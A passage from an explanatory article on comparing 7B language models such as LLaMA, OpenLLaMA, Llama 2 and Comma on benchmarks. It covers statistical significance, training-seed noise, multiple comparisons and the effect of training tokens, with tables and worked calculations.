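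Compared with LLaMA, OpenLLaMA gains 8 points in total on these six rows, half of them on RTE, and loses 9 on the other eight. With the first scores, LLaMA averages 63.0 on those eight tests and OpenLLaMA averages 61.9. LLaMA is ahead on six of them, and OpenLLaMA is ahead on ARC-Easy and, by one point, on OpenBookQA. With the second scores, excluding the doubtful ARC-Easy result, LLaMA is ahead by 1 to 4 points on all seven remaining tests.

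A deficit of 1.1 points is larger than it sounds, because average scores on these tests do not differ very widely between models. GPT-J averages 59.1 on the same eight tests and LLaMA 13B averages 65.1. The gap between LLaMA 7B and OpenLLaMA 7B is about half as large as the gap between LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B, which has nearly twice as many parameters.

The 13B models offer a partial check, since the OpenLLaMA team trained a 13B model on RedPajama too. With the first scores, LLaMA 13B leads OpenLLaMA 13B by 3 points on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, 2 on PIQA and 1 on ReCoRD, much like the gaps between the 7B models. OpenLLaMA 13B leads by 4 on BoolQ. With length normalization, the two 13B models tie on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and PIQA. This makes it less likely that OpenLLaMA has a general weakness on such tests, though the 7B model could still have a small one.

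### Comparisons by other groups

Kandpal and colleagues compared LLaMA 7B, an "OpenLLaMA-7B" and other models with their own. They used OLMES with five solved examples on MMLU and none on the other tests. On the two programming tests, they gave each model ten attempts per task and counted a task as solved if at least one attempt passed.

| Test | LLaMA 7B | OpenLLaMA 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
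| HumanEval | 19.9 | 27.6 | +7.7 |
| MBPP | 27.9 | 33.9 | +6.0 |
| MMLU | 34.8 | 40.3 | +5.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.8 | 62.8 | +1.0 |
| PIQA | 77.2 | 78.0 | +0.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.5 | 44.5 | 0.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 51.2 | 50.8 | −0.4 |
| SIQA | 50.3 | 49.7 | −0.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 67.9 | 67.2 | −0.7 |
| BoolQ | 75.4 | 72.6 | −2.8 |
| HellaSwag | 76.2 | 72.6 | −3.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 54.5 | +1.2 |

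The paper does not say which version of OpenLLaMA it used. The HumanEval score suggests v2, because v1's tokenizer removes the indentation that Python programs need. The HellaSwag score fits v1 better, since v1 is 1 point behind LLaMA on normalized HellaSwag in the developers' own table, while v2 is 2 points ahead. But v1 is very unlikely to beat LLaMA at programming, as this model does, so these results are probably not an independent test of v1.

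They are still a useful check on the general picture. OpenLLaMA's lead in the average comes entirely from programming and MMLU. On the other eight tests, LLaMA averages 63.1 and OpenLLaMA 62.3. The largest differences are on HellaSwag and BoolQ, where v1 also trails in the developers' comparison. LLaMA's MMLU score is close to the one Meta published for answering with letters, so OpenLLaMA's 5.5-point lead may partly be because it is better at answering that way.

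The scores may not all come from the same run. Kandpal and colleagues followed the method of the first OLMo paper, and their ARC-Challenge scores for MPT-7B and Llama 2 7B are identical to that paper's. They may have repeated the tests exactly or copied the older scores. If they copied LLaMA's scores and ran OpenLLaMA themselves, small differences in software could explain some of the smaller gaps between the two models.

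LAION's comparison does not include OpenLLaMA, but it includes OpenLM-7B, a similar model from a separate project. OpenLM-7B uses LLaMA's architecture with a different tokenizer and a small change to one type of layer, and about 73 percent of its training text came from RedPajama. After training on 1.25 trillion tokens, a quarter more than LLaMA 7B, it averaged 61 percent on eleven tests without solved examples, against 64 percent for LLaMA 7B.

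OpenLM-7B scored 1 point higher than LLaMA on ARC-Easy but 5 points lower on HellaSwag and 7 points lower on BoolQ. OpenLLaMA v1 also does relatively well on ARC-Easy and falls behind on the other two. The two models may share this pattern because their training text has something in common, but their data and settings differ enough that it could be a coincidence.

The largest gap in LAION's table is on Jeopardy, a set of quiz questions, where OpenLM-7B scores 21 and LLaMA 33. OpenLM's score fluctuated between 15 and 23 during training, so a single measurement is not very precise, but it stayed well below LLaMA's. A model trained on RedPajama can evidently score close to LLaMA on multiple-choice tests and still recall far fewer facts.

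### Where the two models are comparable

Geng and Liu describe OpenLLaMA's performance as comparable to both LLaMA and GPT-J on most tasks. This is a modest claim, since GPT-J is clearly weaker than LLaMA on several of them. OpenLLaMA 7B v1 nearly matches LLaMA on HellaSwag, which tests how well a model continues descriptions of everyday scenes, with a normalized score of 72 against LLaMA's 73 and GPT-J's 66. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, it scores 71, about halfway between GPT-J's 66 and LLaMA's 75.

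There is a good case that OpenLLaMA 7B v1 is comparable to LLaMA 7B on tests where the model chooses between short texts, especially texts about everyday situations and practical tasks. Results on school science are mixed, with LLaMA ahead on the Challenge questions and OpenLLaMA ahead on the Easy ones by the raw rule. For this kind of ability, RedPajama was a good enough substitute for Meta's unreleased data that two researchers could train a model that scored within a few points of LLaMA.

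The ANLI and WiC results don't support any claim about how the two models reason about language, because neither model can do those tests. v1 is unsuitable for programming. The developers' table has no MMLU, TriviaQA or GSM8K results, so it doesn't show whether v1 matches LLaMA on academic subjects, general knowledge or mathematics. OpenLM-7B's Jeopardy result is a reason to expect that v1 might not match LLaMA on general knowledge.

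## When is a gap between two 7B models larger than chance?

Two equally good 7B models would seldom get exactly the same score. A different but equally suitable set of questions might have favoured the lower-scoring model. Chance also affects training, because each run begins with random parameter values, so training twice by the same recipe gives two slightly different models. Either kind of chance could easily explain Llama 2 7B's 1.7-point loss to LLaMA 7B on ARC-Challenge, but its 10.2-point gain on MMLU is far too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

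### The questions in the test

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from a very large imaginary pool of similar questions. The score on the test is then an estimate of the score on the whole pool. Its standard error is the typical size of the mistake in that estimate. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, then

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

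and the standard error of the gap between models A and B is

SE(gap) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

If the two models were equally good, a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors would occur 5 percent of the time. Researchers usually call a gap that large statistically significant.

ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, and Meta reported 47.6 percent for LLaMA 7B and 45.9 for Llama 2 7B:

LLaMA 7B: √(0.476 × 0.524 / 1,172) = 0.0146

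Llama 2 7B: √(0.459 × 0.541 / 1,172) = 0.0146

SE(gap) = √(0.0146² + 0.0146²) = 0.0206, or 2.1 points

The gap of 1.7 points is about 0.8 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 40 percent of the time.

MMLU has 14,042 questions, so its scores are much more precise. LLaMA 7B scores 35.1 and Llama 2 7B scores 45.3, with standard errors of 0.40 and 0.42 points. The gap of 10.2 points has a standard error of 0.58 points. It is therefore more than 17 standard errors, and the choice of questions cannot plausibly explain it.

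These formulas assume that the questions are independent. In SQuAD and QuAC, several questions share a passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller corrects for this by treating the questions on each passage as a cluster. For DROP, another reading test, this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. A gap on SQuAD is therefore less certain than it would be with the same number of independent questions.

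The standard error also includes random variation in a model's answers. On GSM8K or HumanEval the model writes its answer, and if the software picks tokens at random, a second run can give a different score. Averaging the scores of several answers to each question reduces this part of the error. Multiple-choice scores for base models don't vary this way, apart from small numerical differences between chips, because the tester reads the model's probabilities instead of drawing an answer at random.

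### Comparing the models question by question

The calculation for ARC-Challenge treats the two models as if each had sat a different exam. In fact they answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. A paired test makes use of this by looking only at the questions that exactly one model got right. Meta did not publish these counts, so the ones below are invented to fit its two scores:

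| | Llama 2 7B right | Llama 2 7B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B right | 402 | 156 |
| LLaMA 7B wrong | 136 | 478 |

The 880 questions in which both models were right or both were wrong don't help to tell them apart. Of the other 292, LLaMA won 156 and Llama 2 won 136. If the models were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss, and the typical difference between the two counts would be the square root of their sum:

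(156 − 136) / √(156 + 136) = 20 / 17.1 = 1.2 standard errors

The gap is still not significant, but the paired test is more sensitive than the unpaired one, which put the gap at 0.8 standard errors. The unpaired formula in effect assumes that there are about 584 questions only one model got right, as expected if the two models' results were independent. If there were only 100 such questions, split 60 to 40, the same 20-question lead would be 2.0 standard errors and just significant.

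The figure of 292 comes from a rule of thumb in Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, which studied more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests, the paired standard error of a gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, so pairing usually cuts the error by about 30 percent. The rule doesn't hold on tests like MMLU when models score near chance, because one model's lucky guesses are unrelated to the other's.

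A reader can't run a paired test on two published percentages, since 47.6 and 45.9 are compatible with 100, 292 or 584 questions of this kind. The test requires a record of which questions each model got right, and papers seldom provide one. Madaan and colleagues observe that papers rarely give more than a single number per benchmark. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, also criticizes the lack of error bars and starts from a table of individual questions. Wang asks leaderboards to release results for each question, as some already do. If the weights are open, a reader can also run both models again and save the answers.

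A test may be too small to reveal a real difference, so a gap that is not significant doesn't show that the models are equal. By Miller's method, a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. On ARC-Challenge, that gap is about 4 points under Wang's rule for the paired error. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 1.7 points would require roughly 6,800 questions, almost six times as many as ARC-Challenge has.

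HumanEval is noisier because it has only 164 tasks. Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50 percent must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired test, or by 8 points in a paired test. Averaging over many answers per task lowers the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

### Ten runs of the same 7B model

Measuring the effect of chance in training requires training the same model several times. Madaan and colleagues trained the Llama 2 7B architecture ten times, changing only the seed for the initial parameter values. Each run covered 210 billion tokens and took about 60 hours on 256 A100 chips, or roughly 15,000 GPU-hours.

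The table shows how much the scores varied. The seed standard deviation is the typical distance of one run from the average of the ten. The 95 percent interval reflects the uncertainty from the choice of questions for a single model, and dividing it by 1.96 gives the standard error. COPA, which most 7B comparisons leave out, has 100 questions about the more likely cause or effect of an event.

| Test | Questions | Average final score | Seed standard deviation | 95% interval | Standard error |
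|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | ±0.93 | 0.47 |
| MMLU, completion | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | ±0.79 | 0.40 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.41 | ±1.99 | 1.02 |
| MMLU, lettered | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | ±0.72 | 0.37 |
| NaturalQuestions | 3,610 | 16.4 | 0.60 | ±1.04 | 0.53 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | ±2.74 | 1.40 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | ±1.07 | 0.55 |
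| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | ±3.98 | 2.03 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | ±8.30 | 4.23 |

The seed standard deviations are averages over 21 checkpoints. Most of the end-of-training values that Madaan and colleagues report are similar to these averages, but HellaSwag's is 0.12 and HumanEval's is 1.75.

Madaan and colleagues conclude that the variation between training seeds is generally well below the 95 percent interval. This comparison slightly understates the seed variation, because it sets one standard deviation against an interval that extends almost two standard errors on each side. The seed standard deviation is larger than the standard error on five of their 14 tests, including NaturalQuestions, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU with letters.

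For two models trained once each, the typical gap due to seeds is √2 times the seed standard deviation. That is 1.1 points on ARC-Challenge, so the 1.7-point gap between Meta's models is well within what chance could produce. On HellaSwag, the typical gap is only 0.3 points and Llama 2 7B gained 1.1, so this gain is better evidence of a real difference even though it is smaller.

Wang objects to using seed variation as the only standard, because all ten runs answered the same questions, so the spread between them doesn't reflect how scores would vary with different questions. Madaan and colleagues had already argued that the seed figure is closer to what a developer needs when choosing between two data mixtures. A careful comparison needs to account for variation from both seeds and questions. A paired test already picks up seed effects that flip individual answers at random, but it can miss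 a seed that raises or lowers the whole score. When Wang compared pairs of runs that differed only in their seeds, statistically significant gaps appeared more often than chance would predict on NaturalQuestions and less often on HellaSwag.

The ten runs are also a limited guide to finished models because they stopped at a fifth of LLaMA 7B's token budget and a tenth of Llama 2 7B's. Madaan and colleagues found that the spread stayed fairly constant as scores rose, which suggests that it may stay similar with longer training. MMLU with letters is a likely exception. All ten models were still scoring near chance on it, so the experiment could not show whether the seed affects when a model learns to use the letters.

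All ten runs also used the same data mixture in the same order. The fixed order may matter little. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models with 300 million parameters varied almost as much in loss when only the initial weights changed (a standard deviation of 0.0076) or only the data order changed (0.0072) as when both did (0.0082). But those models were much smaller than 7B, and the paper measured this variation in loss, not test scores.

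### How noisy are other training runs?

Results from smaller models suggest that 7B runs may be unusually consistent, or that ten of them are too few to show the worst cases. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, even with the data order fixed, though HellaSwag scores were again relatively stable. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent, but two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were outliers with sudden jumps in the loss during training. A standard deviation calculated from a few normal runs would not account for such outliers.

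Models with similar scores can also give quite different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of models that differed only in their seeds and found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On four-option questions, that corresponds to choosing the same option roughly five times in eight.

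Averages over many tests vary less between seeds than scores on a single test. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of standard tests for three seeds of a 3B model. The paper's method of starting training on artificial strings of brackets raised the average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, which is convincing because the gain changed so little across seeds. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain.

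The most extreme recent case comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between their training recipes. They then repeated one recipe with three random seeds, and the resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they estimated that training noise was about twice the error from the choice of questions. The size of this effect doesn't carry over to LLaMA, because they fine-tuned with small add-on modules, which is a different process from pretraining.

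Their formula for the number of runs needed does apply here. With a seed standard deviation of 0.80 on ARC-Challenge, detecting a true 1.7-point gap 90 percent of the time takes about five runs of each recipe. But Meta trained only one LLaMA model of each size, and a single run of Llama 2 7B took 184,320 GPU-hours.

### Choosing tests with less noise

Few developers can afford ten runs, so Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues looked for a cheaper measure in *Signal and Noise* (2025). They trained 20 models with a billion parameters, ten with different initial values and ten with different data orders. Tests whose scores varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run. On ARC-Challenge, the scores of one 1B model ranged over 1.7 points across its final 30 checkpoints, the same as the gap between Meta's two 7B models.

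They therefore define a test's noise as the standard deviation of its scores over the last checkpoints, divided by the average score. Its signal is the largest gap between any two models trained with similar amounts of compute, also divided by the average. On a test with a high signal-to-noise ratio, scores differ much more between models than between checkpoints of the same model.

At the scale of OLMo 2 7B, a later version of OLMo trained on 4 trillion tokens, the ratio is 47 for TriviaQA, 24 for HellaSwag, 8 for GSM8K, 6 for ARC-Challenge, 5 for both PIQA and SIQA, 3 for BoolQ and 2 for OpenBookQA. It is only 3.4 for MMLU, but that figure is probably too low because one odd checkpoint seems to have inflated the noise estimate. When Heineman and colleagues re-estimated the noise from random sets of five of the 30 checkpoints, the result was far off in 17 percent of cases, which is how often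 a set of five would include that checkpoint.

When small models were trained on 25 datasets, their scores on tests with higher ratios better predicted which datasets would give the best 1B models (a correlation of 0.79). Sixteen of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher ratio than the whole test, so adding questions doesn't always raise the ratio. Measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right answers raised it on most tests. A high ratio describes a test in general and doesn't show that a particular gap between two models is larger than chance.

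*Olmo 3* used this method to revise its tests. It replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where possible, and dropped BoolQ because models tended to swing between favouring the more common answer and the less common one. Those swings are a reason for caution about the 4 points by which OpenLLaMA 7B v1 trails LLaMA 7B on BoolQ. The test has more than 3,000 questions, enough to make the gap significant by the standard-error formula, but that formula doesn't account for the chance that a model finished training while it was answering "yes" too often.

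### Twenty tests, twenty chances to be wrong

A 5 percent risk of a false alarm applies to one test chosen in advance. Meta's comparison of LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B has 20. If the models were equally good on all of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant gap would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

so a reader who scans the whole table for significant gaps would more likely than not find one. In half of such tables, the largest gap would exceed 2.1 standard errors. This is the multiple-comparisons problem. It is easy to overlook because a paper that discusses only its most striking result doesn't look like 20 comparisons.

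The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each may have a risk of 0.25 percent, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.0 standard errors. The table applies the unpaired formula to 11 of the 20 tests:

| Test | Change from LLaMA 7B to Llama 2 7B | Standard error of the change | Change in standard errors |
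|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +10.2 | 0.6 | 17.5 |
| AGIEval | +5.4 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| NaturalQuestions | +3.7 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | +2.3 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| GSM8K | +3.6 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| HellaSwag | +1.1 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| HumanEval | +2.3 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| SIQA | −0.6 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| PIQA | −1.0 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | −1.7 | 2.1 | −0.8 |
| MATH | −0.4 | 0.3 | −1.2 |

Three gains pass the stricter threshold, though AGIEval's figure is too high because some of its questions share passages. By Wang's rule, paired tests would probably raise BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K to about 4 standard errors, enough to pass, but HellaSwag only to 2.6. None of the four losses is significant even by the ordinary threshold, so there is no good evidence that Llama 2 7B got worse on any benchmark in this table.

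The correction is strict and will miss some real differences. It suits a reader scanning a table for anything that stands out, but someone who decided beforehand to compare two models on HellaSwag alone can use the ordinary threshold. The direction of the differences is also informative. Llama 2 7B is ahead on 15 of the 20 tests, and 20 fair coin tosses would be at least this lopsided only 4 percent of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure implies, because all 20 scores come from the same two training runs, and one lucky seed could raise several of them together.

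### Significance and causes

A statistically significant gap is unlikely to come from the kind of chance the test accounts for, but it can have any other cause, including the scoring rule. Gu and colleagues scored Llama 2 7B on OpenBookQA under two rules for ranking answers. The same weights got 33.8 percent under the raw rule and 57.8 percent under the ratio rule. With about 500 questions, this gap is nearly 8 standard errors by the unpaired formula.

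The MMLU gain of more than 17 standard errors is just as open to interpretation. Much of it may come from Llama 2 7B's better use of answer letters. Testing on more questions would make the gap more certain but wouldn't show whether the extra tokens, the new data or the test format caused it. To separate those causes, a developer has to change one at a time.

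## How much of a gap comes from the number of training tokens?

Meta trained Llama 2 7B on twice as many tokens as LLaMA 7B, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B on 36 times as many. Training on more tokens raises scores, but the gain per extra token is small at this scale. Going from one to two trillion tokens seems to add about 1 point on most multiple-choice tests and 6 or 7 points on MMLU and programming. Models trained on the same number of tokens often differ by more than that.

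### Training compute of old and new models

The estimate C ≈ 6ND allows models of different sizes and token budgets to be compared by training compute. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo 2 7B was trained on 4.05 trillion tokens. Its successor, Olmo 3 7B, has 6.8 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion. *Olmo Hybrid* describes a closely related model with the same token budget that replaces three quarters of the attention layers with a different kind of layer.

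The Swiss project Apertus trained its 8B model on 15 trillion tokens of text. For the next version, Xu, Turki and colleagues continued the training with about 4 trillion tokens of text, images and audio (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). Mistral AI reportedly trained its Ministral 3 models on only 1 to 3 trillion tokens (*Memory vs. Context?*, 2026).

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Operations (10²²) | Compute relative to LLaMA 7B | Tokens per parameter |
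|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 6.7 | 1 | 4.0 | 1 | 150 |
| Comma v0.1-1T | 7 | 1 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 140 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.7 | 2 | 8.0 | 2 | 300 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 7 | 2 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 290 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 | 1–3 | 4.8–14 | 1.2–3.6 | 125–375 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7 | 4.05 | 17 | 4.2 | 580 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6.8 | 6 | 24 | 6.1 | 880 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 7.0 | 6 | 25 | 6.3 | 860 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 8 | 19 | 91 | 23 | 2,400 |
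| Qwen3 8B | 8.2 | 36 | 177 | 44 | 4,400 |

The Chinchilla study recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute, and even LLaMA 7B had 150. At the recommended ratio, LLaMA 7B's compute would have been enough to train a model with about 18 billion parameters on 370 billion tokens, but that model would need nearly three times as much compute to run. A smaller model keeps improving well beyond the recommended ratio, though more slowly.

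### What the Chinchilla formula predicts

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens grows. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they give:

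1 trillion tokens: 1.6900 + 0.1854 + 0.1793 ≈ 2.055

2 trillion tokens: 1.6900 + 0.1854 + 0.1477 ≈ 2.023

Doubling the number of training tokens lowers the loss by 0.032, which means the model gives the actual next token about 3 percent more probability on geometric average.

The published values turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the points in a chart and fitted the formula again. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the billions, and that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. The corrected formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter instead of about 70, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) contains another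 fit to the same study's data, which gives a still smaller benefit from extra tokens at this scale.

| Coefficients | Loss at 1 trillion tokens | Loss at 2 trillion tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2.055 | 2.023 | 0.032 |
| Refit of 2024 | 2.087 | 2.067 | 0.019 |
| Refit of 2026 | 2.131 | 2.119 | 0.012 |

(The reductions come from the unrounded losses.)

Under the 2024 refit, the 18B model trained on 370 billion tokens would have a loss of 2.070, almost as low as the 2.067 of a 6.7B model trained on two trillion tokens. The 18B model would need half as much compute to train.

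The formula describes Hoffmann and colleagues' own text and tokenizer, so none of these figures is the actual loss of a Meta model. The figures are also extrapolations, because the runs behind the formula used at most 500 billion tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula fits its own data well but predicts larger runs poorly, with errors that grow with the gap in compute. Still, all three fits predict that a second trillion tokens would lower the loss only slightly.

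### Why loss does not give benchmark points

A small reduction in loss can leave a benchmark score unchanged or change it considerably. The loss is an average over every token in a body of text, and most of those tokens are unrelated to any test. A multiple-choice score also changes only when the right answer overtakes the best wrong one. If the right answer's log-probability is 0.5 below that of the best wrong answer, the model still gets the question wrong after an improvement of 0.4 but gets it right after one of 0.6. MMLU scores in the lettered format can also jump when a model learns to use the letters, without a comparable drop in loss.

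*Olmo Hybrid* reports that its hybrid model matched Olmo 3 7B's final loss on web pages with 35 percent fewer training tokens, and its MMLU score with 49 percent fewer. So when the hybrid matched Olmo 3 on MMLU, its loss was still higher than Olmo 3's final loss. The exact percentages are uncertain because each model was trained only once, but models with the same loss can evidently have different MMLU scores.

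Scores usually rise quickly at first and then level off. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), one series of models with about 3 billion active parameters scores 26.2 on MMLU-Redux, the corrected version of MMLU, after 25 billion training tokens, 40.4 after 50 billion, 48.0 after 100 billion and 54.4 after 200 billion. Successive doublings therefore add about 14, 8 and 6 points. These models also process images, and all were trained on far fewer tokens than LLaMA 7B.

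### Models with equal budgets

The Common Pile paper has the best comparison of 7B models trained on about the same number of tokens. Kandpal and colleagues compared their Comma model, trained on one trillion tokens of openly licensed text, with five others, including Stability AI's StableLM. For the programming scores, the models had ten attempts at each task.

| Test | INCITE | LLaMA | StableLM | MPT | OpenLLaMA | Comma 1T | Qwen3 8B (36T) |
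|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 42.8 | 44.5 | 50.8 | 46.5 | 44.5 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 68.4 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 70.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 74.5 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 34.8 | 45.2 | 30.2 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 77.0 |
| BoolQ | 68.6 | 75.4 | 71.7 | 74.2 | 72.6 | 75.7 | 86.1 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 76.2 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 72.6 | 62.6 | 77.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 49.4 | 51.2 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 50.8 |
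| CommonsenseQA | 57.7 | 61.8 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 59.4 | 66.4 |
| PIQA | 76.0 | 77.2 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 70.8 | 78.2 |
| SIQA | 46.9 | 50.3 | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.7 | 50.8 | 55.0 |
| HumanEval | 11.1 | 19.9 | 23.1 | 27.3 | 27.6 | 36.5 | 94.5 |
| MBPP | 15.9 | 27.9 | 32.0 | 33.2 | 33.9 | 35.5 | 67.5 |
| Average | 48.6 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 54.5 | 54.7 | 71.3 |

Apart from INCITE, the models trained on one trillion tokens have averages within 1.3 points of each other. The same five models differ much more on individual tests, with ranges of 15 points on HellaSwag and MMLU and 17 on HumanEval. Comma has the highest average because its good programming scores make up for its poor scores on HellaSwag and PIQA. Since all five models were trained on the same number of tokens, these uneven results most likely come from differences in training data.

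For the larger budget, Kandpal and colleagues compared a second Comma model with Llama 2 7B, a 7B model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OLMo Twin, a version of the first OLMo:

| Test | OLMo Twin | Llama 2 | Comma 2T | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 45.2 | 48.5 | 45.8 | 49.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 67.5 | 69.5 | 71.8 | 67.7 |
| MMLU | 28.2 | 45.8 | 49.8 | 48.5 |
| BoolQ | 71.7 | 80.2 | 78.6 | 71.7 |
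| HellaSwag | 73.4 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 48.0 | 48.4 | 46.2 | 52.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.8 | 62.8 | 64.0 | 66.6 |
| PIQA | 77.9 | 76.7 | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| SIQA | 48.5 | 50.8 | 52.3 | 51.6 |
| HumanEval | 18.2 | 26.1 | 44.2 | 43.1 |
| MBPP | 27.5 | 28.5 | 41.5 | 43.8 |
| Average | 51.6 | 55.8 | 57.4 | 58.8 |

OLMo Twin, trained on two trillion tokens, has a lower average than five of the six models trained on one trillion. StableLM, trained on one trillion, scores 45.2 on MMLU, almost the same as Llama 2 7B, which was trained on two trillion. A model evidently doesn't need a second trillion tokens to reach that score, although Llama 2 7B may have needed them with the data Meta used.

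### What a doubling is worth

The two Comma models are the best evidence on the effect of tokens alone, because both use the same data mixture. The table compares the change between them with two other changes. It lists MMLU and the two programming tests separately from the other eight tests. It gives Qwen3 8B's lead over LLaMA 7B per doubling of compute, since Qwen3 8B used 44 times the compute, or about 5.5 doublings.

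| Change | MMLU, HumanEval and MBPP | Other eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| Comma 1T to Comma 2T | +7.0 | +1.0 |
| LLaMA 7B to Llama 2 7B | +5.9 | +1.1 |
| LLaMA 7B to Qwen3 8B, per doubling | +9.5 | +0.9 |

The gain on the eight tests is about 1 point per doubling of the training tokens in all three rows. The rows could agree partly by luck, since Meta and Alibaba also changed their data and Qwen3 8B is a somewhat larger model. Still, the extra tokens could plausibly explain all of Llama 2 7B's small gain.

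Doubling the number of training tokens raises scores much more when that number is small. In *Small LLMs* (2026), a 4B model trained from scratch averages 46.8 on eight similar tests after 10 billion tokens and 55.5 after 30 billion, a gain of between 5 and 6 points per doubling.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two Comma models. Kandpal and colleagues also trained two variants of the one-trillion-token model, one with larger batches and one with the data in a different arrangement. Without checkpoint averaging, the three versions have average scores of 53.6, 53.8 and 53.5, while the two-trillion-token model scores 2.7 points above the released one-trillion-token model. Scores on single tests vary more. The extra tokens probably did not make the model worse at science, even though its ARC-Challenge score falls by 7 points. The three one-trillion-token versions already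 range from 45.2 to 50.8 on that test, and the ARC-Easy score rises by 3.4 points with the extra tokens.

The Comma comparison is not perfectly controlled either. For the run with twice as many tokens, the developers also quadrupled the batch size and doubled the peak learning rate, so training took half as many updates.

### Differences that equal budgets hide

Comma's training ended with a "cool-down", a final stage on selected high-quality sources while the learning rate fell to zero. For the smaller model, this stage used 37.7 billion tokens, about 4 percent of its training tokens. Kandpal and colleagues then averaged the parameters of ten checkpoints from the cool-down to make the final model. LLaMA's training included neither a cool-down nor checkpoint averaging.

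Checkpoint averaging alone raised Comma 1T's average score from 53.6 to 54.7, which moved it from fourth to first among the six models. The data selected for the cool-down seem to have affected the average score less. The variant with larger batches and no cool-down scored 53.8, slightly higher than the main run's 53.6 before checkpoint averaging. The variant also used different chips, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

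A token budget also omits any training that a model inherits from another. *Small LLMs* compares two 4B models given 30 billion tokens each. The one trained from scratch averages 55.5, while the one made by removing half the parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B averages 68.6, because it starts with much of what the larger model learned. Similarly, Ministral 3 8B learned partly from a 24B "teacher" (*Ministral 3*, 2026), and its modest token budget leaves out the compute used to train that teacher.

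### Equal tokens, unequal text

A trillion tokens can be quite different amounts of text, even with one tokenizer. The figures Walsh and colleagues give for OLMo 2's data work out to about 5.7 bytes per token for web pages and 3.7 for arXiv papers, which are full of formulas and LaTeX commands that break into short tokens. A trillion tokens of web pages is therefore about 55 percent more text than a trillion tokens of arXiv papers.

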